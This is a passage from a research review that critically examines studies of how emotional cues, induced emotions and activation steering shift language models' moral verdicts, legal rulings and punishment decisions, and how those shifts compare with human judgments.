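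Remorse alone determines the sign of some averages in the table. Without it, Qwen-3-30B's average shift for negative emotions changes from +0.15 to −0.38 and GPT-OSS-20B's from +0.12 to −0.04, while GPT-5.1's roughly doubles, from −0.24 to −0.47. Saim and Jiang conclude that the effect of valence is robust once they exclude remorse and relief, but removing the emotions that go against a pattern is bound to strengthen it. The averages depend on which emotions a study includes and how often it uses each one.

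The emotions are also hard to compare with one another because they accompany different acts. GPT-5.1 had instructions to choose plausible emotions that would create a strong moral contrast, so remorse was paired with acts that people might well regret. If the models rated those acts low to begin with, the ratings had more room to rise. Assigning the emotions at random, or pairing every situation with all twelve, would remove this problem.

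### Collapse and flip

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, from the Justice part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments by Hendrycks and colleagues. The claims come in groups of four that differ only in the reason given. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Two of the reasons are reasonable (it is their anniversary, or it is her birthday) and two are unreasonable (his brother has died, or she cheated on him). All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions.

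For each group, Saim and Jiang compute the gap

*G* = mean rating of the reasonable claims − mean rating of the unreasonable claims

A "collapse" occurs when the emotion shrinks the gap in absolute size, and a "flip" occurs when it changes the gap's sign. Suppose a model gives the anniversary and birthday claims an average of 5.5 and the other two an average of 3.0, so *G* is 2.5. With anger added, the averages become 4.0 and 4.5, so *G* is −0.5. This is a collapse because the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5 in absolute size, and a flip because the model now rates expecting dinner after cheating as more acceptable than expecting it on an anniversary.

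| Model | Collapse, positive / negative emotion | Flip, positive / negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% / 51% | 11% / 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 52% / 40% | 18% / 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% / 42% | 14% / 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26% / 50% | 7% / 7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% / 44% | 3% / 4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18% / 58% | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18% / 30% | 4% / 3% |

The collapse rates are less alarming than they look, because a drop in the gap from 2.5 to 2.0 counts as much as a drop to zero, and random changes in the ratings would shrink the gap about as often as they widened it. The ends of the scale also produce collapses. If a negative emotion takes two points off every claim but the scale stops at 1, ratings of 6 and 2 become 4 and 1. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3 even though the emotion counted equally against both claims. The results are consistent with this, since negative emotions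 lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, and positive emotions raised the ratings of unreasonable claims more.

Flips are more serious, but not every flip is an error. Some may be cases where a model originally rated the unreasonable claims higher and the emotion corrected the order. Saim and Jiang's formula also counts a tie as a flip. The abstract describes the effect as reversing "binary moral judgments" in up to 20% of cases, but the models gave ratings, and the reversals were in the order of two averages. We don't know how often the order would reverse if a model rated the same claims again, so a flip rate of 3 or 4% could be mostly noise. The 16 to 20% that three of the models show with negative emotions is harder to dismiss as noise.

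### Whether larger models shift less

Saim and Jiang conclude that larger models are less susceptible to emotion. OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, so the clearest evidence comes from the two Llama models and the two Qwen models. In both pairs, the larger model has smaller average shifts on the contested situations and fewer flips. Flips fall from 18 and 19% in the smaller Qwen model to 3 and 4% in the larger one.

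Other figures don't fit the claim. Qwen-3-30B's shifts vary more between situations than Qwen-3-8B's, for both kinds of emotion. In situations where people broadly agree, positive emotions raised the larger model's ratings by 1.13 points and the smaller model's by 0.97. GPT-OSS-20B has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, yet it flipped more often with positive emotions. Gemini-3-Flash has the highest collapse rate in the table, 58% with negative emotions.

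Size is also an ambiguous measure here. The larger Qwen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model uses. The larger model's lower flip rate may come from differences in training. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the two 8-billion-parameter models followed the valence of the emotion much more than the other five did.

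### Whether people shift

According to Saim and Jiang, people do not show the systematic shifts that models do. They base this on four annotators, who each rated 100 of the situations in all three versions.

| Annotator | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 | 0.57 |
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 | −0.13 |
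| 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 | −0.77 |
| Mean | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.04 |

Annotators 1 and 4 both responded to valence more strongly than GPT-5.1 did, but in opposite directions. One treated negative emotions as aggravating and the other treated them as excuses, so averaging their ratings hides both responses.

Four people are also too few to establish an average. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.56, which gives a standard error of 0.28. With only three degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the average person's difference is

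−0.04 ± 3.18 × 0.28, or about −0.94 to 0.85

Four of the seven models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen-3-30B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash) fall within this range, so the human data give no reason to think that they respond to valence differently from people. The data do suggest that the two 8-billion-parameter models respond more strongly than people do. Llama-3.3-70B is just outside the range.

For individual emotions, people and models agree more than the averages suggest. Remorse raised the ratings of all four annotators, as it did in most models. Compassion also raised the annotators' ratings, by 0.3 to 1.9 points, and pride tended to lower them, as it did in most models. People and models differ mainly on anger and disgust, which consistently lowered the models' ratings but had no consistent effect on people's. These results are rough because each negative emotion had only about 17 situations, assuming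 the sample used the emotions equally.

Showing each annotator all three versions may also have changed the answers. Someone who sees the same act three times can tell what the researcher changed. They may repeat their first rating to be consistent, or think deliberately about how much the emotion should count. It would be better to show each person only one version of each situation, as Bartels did, to recruit a few hundred people, and to test the models on the same texts in separate sessions.

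### When a shift is not a mistake

Saim and Jiang treat the models' shifts as a vulnerability because, they argue, the emotion is not directly tied to the act. But one of their templates presents the emotion as the motive for the act. Changing "Out of anger, I cut my daughter off from the internet" to "Out of compassion, I cut my daughter off from the internet" changes why the parent acted. People ordinarily think better of an act done from a good motive, and many ethical theories support that judgment.

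Remorse can also matter as a sign that the narrator recognises the wrong and may not repeat it. This gives a person who is judging the narrator a reason to raise the rating, but not a person who is judging only the act, because remorse doesn't change what the narrator did to anyone. The rating scale mixes these two judgments, since its highest point covers acts that are "praiseworthy" as well as entirely acceptable. Asking separately how acceptable the act is and how much blame the narrator deserves would show which judgment the emotion affects. There would be little to object to if remorse reduced blame without changing how acceptable the act was rated.

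Criticism is easier to justify in the anniversary dinner case. If a claim to dinner is reasonable on an anniversary, it's hard to see how the woman's anger could make it less reasonable than the claim of someone who has cheated. Reversing the order in that group would be a mistake even if some change in the ratings was justified.

### Emotions given to the model

Earlier studies assigned the emotion to the model. In *EAI*, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024) added a line to the prompt telling models from 2023 and 2024 that "now you are" angry, sad, happy, disgusted or afraid, "which can affect your choice". The models then labeled scenarios from ETHICS as wrong or not wrong and chose between actions in MoralChoice, the dataset that Sauter and Schirmer later adapted.

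Negative emotions reduced most models' accuracy on ETHICS. GPT-4 was the least affected, and its accuracy rose slightly. Under negative emotions, Llama 2 13B and 70B did worse on acceptable scenarios and much better on wrong ones, because they tended to label everything as wrong.

This suggests that the emotion changed how readily the models condemned an act, and not necessarily how well they could tell right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of wrong acts that a model labels wrong, *F* the share of acceptable acts that it labels wrong, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The ability to tell the two kinds of act apart is then

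*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Suppose a hypothetical model condemns 80% of wrong acts and 10% of acceptable ones when neutral, but 97% and 40% when told it is angry. With equal numbers of both kinds of act, its accuracy falls from 85% to about 79%. But *d′* is 2.1 in both cases, so the model still distinguishes wrong acts from acceptable ones equally well and has only become harsher. Mozikov and colleagues chart their ethical results without giving the numbers needed to compute *d′* for Llama 2.

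On MoralChoice, emotions had little effect on most models when one action was clearly better. In ambiguous cases, they made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more likely to choose an action and GPT-4o less likely. A researcher who discarded non-answers would therefore compare different sets of cases with and without the emotion.

The effects in bargaining games were larger. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. GPT-3.5 accepted 32% of offers with no emotion in the prompt, 62% when told it was happy, 15% when sad, 5% when disgusted and almost none when angry. Human studies also find that happiness raises acceptance and sadness and anger lower it. However, GPT-3.5's acceptance rate without an emotion ranged from 26% to 47% over five identical runs at temperature 0, so smaller effects, such as the drop to 24% when told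 it was afraid, could be noise. The phrase "which can affect your choice" also encourages the model to act out the emotion.

#### Anxious text and neutral text

*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) included a neutral comparison, which most of these studies lack. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write passages of about 100 words on something that made them anxious, and neutral passages stating a fact, such as the origin of the chocolate chip cookie. They then placed these passages before questions to six models, including GPT-4 and Claude-1.

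The questions measured social bias, not moral judgment. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to identify who was uncomfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

Anxious passages multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 compared with no passage, and neutral passages multiplied them by about 2.0. The difference between the two was not significant, so almost any preceding text seems to have had this effect. Without the neutral passages, the increase would have looked like an effect of anxiety.

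Some evidence still supports anxiety itself as the explanation. Coda-Forno and colleagues also gave the models an anxiety questionnaire after each passage, and the models showed slightly more bias after passages that produced higher scores. Each additional unit on the questionnaire was associated with about 8% higher odds of a biased answer. GPT-4 and Claude-1 did not show this link, possibly because they had seen the bias questions in training, as OpenAI has confirmed for GPT-4.

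#### A newer test with moral verdicts

Several studies from 2026 induce emotions in newer models but don't measure moral verdicts. *B3Emo* (Stepin, Mozikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in strategic interactions. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) also concerns strategic decisions, and *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) concerns a gambling task.

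*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) did include moral verdicts. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and induced emotions either by telling it to pretend to feel them or by altering its internal activity directly. Under both methods, disgust made the model condemn acts in short moral stories more severely, though its condemnation still rose with the harm it attributed to each act. Anger made it assign heavier punishments in legal cases.

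In a third test, Qwen3-4B did not match the human pattern. In experiments, angry people give less to welfare recipients than people in a neutral state, and sad people give more. Telling the model to feel these emotions had no consistent effect on how much assistance it assigned, and altering its internal activity toward either emotion made it assign more.

A model told to feel an emotion may be applying descriptions of that emotion from its training text. In one example from Tak and colleagues, the related model Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow while pretending to be afraid. It first wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human, then worked out what such a person would choose. The disgust results could have the same explanation. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still debate how large and reliable the effect of unrelated disgust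 is in people. A model that becomes harsher whenever the prompt mentions disgust may therefore be following a common belief about how people behave rather than their actual behaviour.

### Whose emotion it is

So far, anger and disgust have made models' verdicts harsher whether the emotion was assigned to the narrator or to the model. Saim and Jiang's models gave angry narrators lower ratings, and assigning anger to the model made Llama 2 quicker to condemn and Qwen3-4B more punitive. The reasons may differ, because a narrator's anger suggests a bad motive, while a judge's anger is not evidence about the act.

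For other emotions, the direction of the effect probably depends on who has them. A narrator's remorse counts in the narrator's favour, but a judge who feels remorse about something else has no reason to be lenient. An act done out of compassion seems kinder, while a judge who feels compassion for the victim may be stricter. None of these studies assigned remorse or compassion to the judge, so the prediction is untested. The effect of a user's emotion on moral verdicts is also unknown. Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that models might become more biased when a user writes anxiously, but the anxious passages in their experiment described the model's own feelings. They note that someone else's anxiety could have a different effect.

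To find out, researchers would have to keep the story the same and vary who is described as feeling the emotion. In a story about a woman who reads her husband's messages, the prompt could describe her as angry, describe him as angry, or tell the model that it is angry about a delayed train. The woman's anger may reveal her motive and the husband's may reveal how much the act hurt him, so either could justify a different verdict. The delayed train has nothing to do with the couple, so if anger about the train made the model's verdict harsher than a neutral sentence of the same length did, emotion would clearly be biasing the judgment.

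## Sympathy and anger in everyday disputes, court cases and punishment games

Most of the dilemmas discussed so far are a few lines long and ask only for a moral verdict. When people use a model for advice about a quarrel or for legal work, the emotional content is part of a longer story or has to be weighed against rules. Researchers have compared models with people on Reddit disputes, a criminal appeal, and a game in which an observer can pay to punish unfairness. Models seem to respond less to emotion than people do in the disputes and the appeal, but more in the game.

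### Disputes posted on Reddit

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models the full text of 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum that also supplied Saim and Jiang's one-line situations. Each model chose one of the forum's five verdicts and explained its choice in a paragraph. The verdicts were: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information. The human verdict came from the highest-scoring comment on each post. The posts date from October 2022 to March 2023, and newer models have since replaced all seven.

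Agreement is measured here by Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

| | Other party at fault | Poster at fault | α with Redditors | α with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76% | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
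| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

Even GPT-4's agreement with Redditors is modest. With these verdict rates, chance alone would produce agreement on about 60% of posts, so an α of 0.34 means that GPT-4 agreed with the top comment on about 73%. A program that always blamed the other party would agree on 76%, but its α would be about −0.1 because it would miss every post that Redditors condemn. Mistral scored low because it took the question more literally. It mostly answered that both or neither were at fault, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen noticed that its responses discussed whether "asshole" was a fair word for anyone.

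#### What the study measured about emotion

Saim and Jiang cite this study as showing that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on to reach verdicts, but its evidence for that is much weaker than the citation suggests. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not vary the emotional content of any post, and their remark about emotional context is based on one example.

In that example, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety and would have to ask the staff to unlock it. The top comment condemns her for trying to teach a lesson at a moment when her sister's life could be ruined. Most of the models' answers weighed the sister's wish for support against her need for independence but gave no importance to what she needed to buy. That detail is at least as practical as it is emotional, because the drug has to be taken soon.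 GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached the same verdict as the comment, and both mentioned a lack of empathy. Llama 2's agreement means little, because it blamed the poster in 79% of all cases. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the post partly because it had drawn five different verdicts, and they call for further work on whether the observation holds elsewhere.

They also trained classifiers to detect six moral themes in the explanations, including "Feelings". Redditors' comments contained this theme more often than the models' explanations did. The models may have given feelings less weight, or only written about them less. The most popular comment on a post is also unusual, since hundreds of readers may have voted for it because it was vivid.

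When GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku did mention feelings, they blamed the poster more often, as Redditors did, and Claude Haiku cleared the poster nearly 30% less often. This doesn't show that feelings changed the verdict, because the models were explaining a label they had already chosen, and a model that has blamed someone for hurting a friend will naturally mention the friend's feelings. Replacing the contraception with a bottle of shampoo would be a better test. If people judged the new version more leniently and the models didn't, the models would have missed something that people use to judge these disputes.

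In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models reproduce human judgments only where people largely agree. This fits the modest agreement on Reddit posts, but it doesn't show that emotion is the reason.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case file portrays the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision is either consistent with precedent or not, which makes four versions. The portrayal has no legal bearing on the appeal.

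Spamann and Klöhn (2016) first ran the experiment on US federal judges, in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The rate at which the judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while precedent had no detectable effect. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and finds that the students, unlike the judges, followed the law rather than sympathy. GPT-4o behaved like the students. It followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the students, according to Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*.

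With about 15 judges for each defendant, the 45-point difference has a standard error of up to 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 10 to 80 points. Precedent could likewise have moved the judges by 20 or 30 points without the experiment detecting it. The contrast with GPT-4o is clear for sympathy but less certain for precedent.

GPT-4o follows precedent almost every time, which also makes any effect of sympathy hard to detect. As with the lean towards "no" in the trolley cases, a bias shifts a settled verdict much less than an undecided one, so GPT-4o could mildly favour sympathetic defendants and still follow precedent in almost every case. Such a tendency would be easier to detect in a version of the appeal where the precedents conflict.

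#### The reasons judges give

The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character. They discussed precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and other legal and policy considerations. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o, by contrast, sometimes acknowledges the sympathetic facts but always dismisses them as legally irrelevant.

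Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, including telling it to consider sympathy and asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither of these worked. The wrong prediction is a factual error rather than a difference in values. Spamann and Klöhn had asked law professors for a similar prediction, and the professors also expected precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. Both the professors and GPT-4o may have learned how judges decide largely from what judges write.

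In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner similarly argued that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind the decisions. The Claude-written summary attributes the formalism to GPT-4o's architecture, but a handful of unsuccessful prompts can't establish that, since training on legal texts would explain the result just as well.

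#### The 2026 follow-up

Posner also described a second experiment, in which human judges and models decided which state's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the rules correctly every time. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so strict rule-following is not unique to GPT-4o.

This experiment provides much less evidence about sympathy. The human results come from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The experiment varied the law, its form (a strict rule or a flexible standard), and which side deserved sympathy. It found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges. With 61 judges, the standard error is at most about 13 points, so an effect as large as the 45 points in the war-crimes case would probably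 have been detected. Judges do not respond to sympathy in every case, and the claim that they respond to it more than models do rests mainly on one appeal with 31 participants.

Whether GPT-4o's behaviour is a fault depends on what we want from a judge. Posner and Saran suggest that experienced judges may depart from the rules for good reasons, such as avoiding an unjust result. Such departures are easier to defend when a rule works badly in an unusual case than when the only difference is that one defendant is more likeable than another.

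### Paying to punish an unfair split

Sympathy conflicts with the rules in the appeal, whereas anger and a common norm of fairness favour the same choice in a third-party punishment game. In this game, one player divides a sum of money with another, and an observer with no stake in the division can give up some of their own money to punish the divider. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used the game to compare 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

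Two players have earned 30 points together. Player 1 proposes a split, which ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in Player 1's favour, and Player 2 has to accept it. An observer receives 10 points and can spend some of them to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. The cost of doing so is set at random between 0 and 9 points. If the split is 18:12 and punishment costs 4 points, an observer who punishes is left with 6 points, Player 1 with none and Player 2 with 12. An observer who accepts the split keeps all 10 points, and the players keep their 18 and 12. Every observer plays 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten costs, with new players each time.

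Liu and colleagues asked for two numbers from −100 to 100, one for the valence of the feeling and one for its arousal, or intensity. They asked after the observer saw the split and again after the decision, and they did not tell anyone to be angry. People clicked on a grid, and the models wrote the numbers out. Liu and colleagues ran each model 1,017 times in June and July 2025, each time with a description of one human participant, including age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires.

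All four models reported more negative feelings about unfair splits than people did, by 19 points for DeepSeek-V3 and up to 48 for DeepSeek-R1. They also punished more often. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models' punishment rates jumped between the 15:15 and 16:14 splits, then stayed high, and generally depended less on cost.

#### Whether emotion outweighs cost

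To measure how much each factor mattered, Liu and colleagues trained a separate statistical program to predict every decision from the inequality of the split, the cost, and the reported valence and arousal. They then used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The table shows the summary score for each factor. Factors with positive scores promote punishment, and those with negative scores discourage it.

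| | Emotion | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | +0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.08 | +0.14 |

By this measure, cost matters more than emotion for people, but the reverse is true for three of the models. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the description because its emotion score is lower than the human one and it punished more when punishment cost more.

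But the scores describe the prediction program, which can't distinguish an emotion from a judgment of unfairness expressed as one. A model could follow the rule "punish every unequal split" and, when asked how it feels, write +40 for equal splits and −60 for all others. Its reported valence and the inequality of the split would then predict its decisions equally well. The program could use either one, so the credit it gives emotion would be partly arbitrary. Cost would get no credit, because the rule ignores it. The model would therefore seem to put emotion above cost, even though its decisions depend only on the rule.

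The real models resemble this example in their sharp jump at 16:14. Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as a learned rule to punish unfairness, which the models apply with little adjustment for circumstances. The same data would also fit models that put fairness above cost. The models may also have had less reason to weigh cost, since points are worth nothing to them. Each point was worth only 0.01 yuan to the human participants, yet they still punished less when it cost more.

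In people, the part of the effect of unfairness that ran through reported feelings became weaker as punishment became more expensive. In o3-mini it tripled in size, from 0.039 at low cost to 0.117 at high cost. This seems to support a role for emotion in o3-mini's decisions, but the increase could happen without any change in that role. If o3-mini punishes almost every unfair split when punishment is cheap, its decisions vary too little for feelings to explain much. When the cost rises, some decisions change, and the reported feelings can vary along with them. People punish less to begin with, so at high cost they may punish too rarely for their feelings to explain as much.

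#### What happens when nobody asks about feelings

Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking about feelings. Their regression coefficients imply that asking about feelings roughly doubled the odds that people punished. The next table shows this effect alongside the correlation between reported valence and punishment. A more negative correlation means that worse feelings went with more punishment.

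| | Correlation of valence with punishment | Odds of punishing when asked about feelings, relative to not being asked |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 2.0 times |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2.1 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 times |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | about 170 times |

Liu and colleagues regard the increase as causal evidence that the models use emotion in their decisions. It is good evidence that the question affects the decisions. But if it does so by bringing out a feeling that drives punishment, we would expect the largest effect in the models whose reported feelings are most closely linked to punishment. The order among the four models is exactly the reverse. The question affected GPT-3.5 by far the most, although its reported feelings had almost no connection with its decisions.

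The question might also affect decisions by making the model consider the split again, or by implying that the split is something to have feelings about. To separate these effects from emotion, Liu and colleagues gave some human participants simple sums on the same grid. The sums did not change how often people punished, and people punished more after reporting emotions than after doing sums. The published test of that difference treats some 1,420 decisions by 142 people as independent, which overstates its certainty, but a separate comparison of the same people before and during the emotion reports also found an increase in punishment.

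Liu and colleagues report results for the sums control only for people, so any question before the decision might have raised punishment in models. This concern is realistic because Coda-Forno and colleagues found that neutral passages increased GPT-3.5-era models' social bias as much as anxious ones did. Asking a model to rate the *unfairness* of the split from −100 to 100 would be an even better control than sums. If that raised punishment as much as the emotion question did, the question would not need to mention feelings to have this effect.

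### Why the same models can look cold or outraged

These tasks differ in several ways at once, and so do the models. GPT-3.5 was harsher than people in both the Reddit study and the game, but the original appeal study tested only GPT-4o.

| Task | Role given to the model | Rules | How emotion enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line templates | Rater of acceptability | None beyond the rating scale | A word names the narrator's emotion |
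| Reddit posts | Evaluator of a dispute | Definitions of five verdicts | The story states or implies it |
| Appeal | Judge | Law and precedent | The portrayal of the defendant implies it |
| Punishment game | A person with a described temperament | None about when to punish | The model reports its own feelings |

The rules probably explain most of the contrast between the appeal and the game. A model that applied the most obvious rule in each would ignore sympathy for a defendant and punish a 16:14 split at almost any cost. It would seem cold in court and outraged in the game, even though it treated emotion the same way in both. Researchers could test this explanation by making sympathy and fairness conflict in the game. For example, Player 1 could keep 18 points and explain that the extra will pay for a child's medicine. A model that responds to emotion should then punish less often, while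 a model that follows the equal-split rule should punish as often as before.

The role that a prompt gives a model may also matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses Reddit disputes, tells the model that it is "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas". Liu and colleagues instead gave their models the profile of a person, with scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity, so the models were writing as someone who can get upset. When Liu and colleagues removed the profiles, the link between the models' reported emotions and their decisions was less like the one in humans. But Posner and Saran's prompts did not make GPT-4o rule like a human judge, so changing the role may have little effect when the law points clearly to one answer.

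The effect of length is harder to assess because longer texts also contain more reasons for a verdict, and none of these studies lengthened a text while keeping the reasons and the emotion the same. In one of Saim and Jiang's situations, about buying a puppy from a breeder, "Feeling joy" accounts for two of the eighteen words, and little else differs from the original. The post about emergency contraception has about 150 words, and a case file is longer still, so a single emotional cue is one of many details that could affect the verdict.

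The contraception post also suggests that models respond more to stated emotions than to implied ones. The post says that the sister has social anxiety, and all seven models mentioned her anxiety in their explanations. It doesn't say that she is afraid of being pregnant, and most of the models overlooked that fear. Saim and Jiang likewise contrast the Reddit result with their own, in which the models reacted strongly to emotions that the text named. If the distinction holds in other posts, a user who writes "I'm terrified" would influence a model's advice more than one who describes a terrifying situation in a flat tone.

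These factors would conflict in medical triage, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen list as a use of language models. Suppose two patients with the same medical score need the last intensive care bed, and one patient's file includes a letter from his daughter begging the hospital to save him. If rules matter most, the letter should have little effect on a model given a protocol for breaking ties, and more effect on a model asked only who should get the bed. If explicit wording matters most, a letter that says "we are desperate" should have more effect than one that only describes the family's situation, with or without the protocol.

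## Experiments that alter emotion-related activity inside a model

All the experiments on emotional detail and most of those on induced emotions changed the text a model read. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also keep the text the same and alter how the model processes it, usually through activation steering. If the verdict then changes, the internal alteration must have caused the change.

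### How steering works

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Sauter and Schirmer steered, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt carries information about the whole case, and the model uses it to compute its answer.

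To build a steering vector, a researcher gives the model the hostage dilemma with and without the terrified screams, records the hidden state at the last token each time, and subtracts one from the other. Content shared by both versions, such as the gang and its leader, largely cancels out. The difference reflects the added phrase, but also quirks of that story. Averaging the differences from many dilemmas reduces the quirks and keeps what the vivid versions have in common. The researcher can then add this average to the hidden states while the model reads a new case.

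The averaging matters because single dilemmas give very different results. Sauter and Schirmer measured how similar the differences were by their cosine, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between two dilemmas' differences averaged only 0.20. If *n* differences have equal length and an average cosine of *c*, the part they share makes up *nc* / (*nc* + 1 − *c*) of the squared length of their average. That share is 20% for one dilemma and 96% for the 106 used here.

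Sauter and Schirmer used a weighted average, which gives more influence to dilemmas where the vivid text had a larger effect on the model's choice. If *h* is the hidden state and *P* is the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action, then for dilemma *i*

*u*ᵢ = *h*(vivid version) − *h*(plain version)

*w*ᵢ = max(0, *P*(vivid version) − *P*(plain version))

and the steering vector is

*s* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

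Suppose vivid detail raises the probability of breaking the rule by 0.30 in one dilemma and 0.10 in another, and lowers it by 0.05 in a third. The dilemmas get weights of 0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the vector is three quarters the first dilemma's difference and one quarter the second's.

To steer the model, they replaced *h* with *h* + α*s* at one of the middle layers, for every token of the prompt, then rescaled the result to the original length of *h*. The strength α is positive to push the model towards the vivid versions and negative to push it away.

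### Steering the verdicts of Llama 3.1

Sauter and Schirmer tested the vector on 32 dilemmas they had not used to build it, at whole-number strengths from −5 to 5. With the vivid versions, each unit of strength raised the probability of breaking the rule by 2.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 3.0). Negative strengths lowered the probability and positive ones raised it, so disruption of the model alone can't explain the effect. This is good evidence that the direction causally affects the verdicts, although only in this one small model.

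The regression lines suggest that the vector did something other than control the model's sensitivity to context, which is how the researchers describe the result. They also steered the model on the plain versions, and the two lines together show the gap between versions that would result from steering the model equally on both. The table's figures come from those lines. Its middle columns give the change in rule-breaking, in percentage points, relative to the unsteered plain version.

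| Strength | Vivid version steered | Plain version steered | Vivid minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −10.6 | −15.1 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 2.4 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 15.4 | 12.9 | 2.5 |

The −1.1 should be zero, so the lines are off by about a point. Even so, the last column barely changes with strength, and the small change is in the opposite direction from the one expected. The vector made the model more or less willing to break rules whether or not the text described any suffering. A legal assistant that ran permanently at −5 would break fewer rules, but a vivid plea would still affect its decisions about as much as before. The lines for the vectors built from stated benefits and from family ties lead to the same conclusion.

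Steering at a strength of about −1 is enough to cancel the effect of vivid detail if it applies only to the vivid cases. At −5, the model is less willing to break the rule after reading about the suffering than it was before. Sauter and Schirmer also tried a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the case, that told the model to keep "a professional and objective distance" from the emotional aspects. Steering at −5 produced a more negative shift than this prompt did, but that isn't a better result, because the aim of muting is a shift of zero. Steering at 5 raised rule-breaking more than a prompt telling the model to give weight to people's distress. The practical advantage of steering is that its strength is adjustable, whereas finding a prompt wording with the right effect takes trial and error.

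#### The cost to other abilities

Steering can damage abilities unrelated to the target. Sauter and Schirmer report losses of 1 to 3 percentage points on general tests. For example, setting the emotional vector to −5 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 68.8% to 65.8%.

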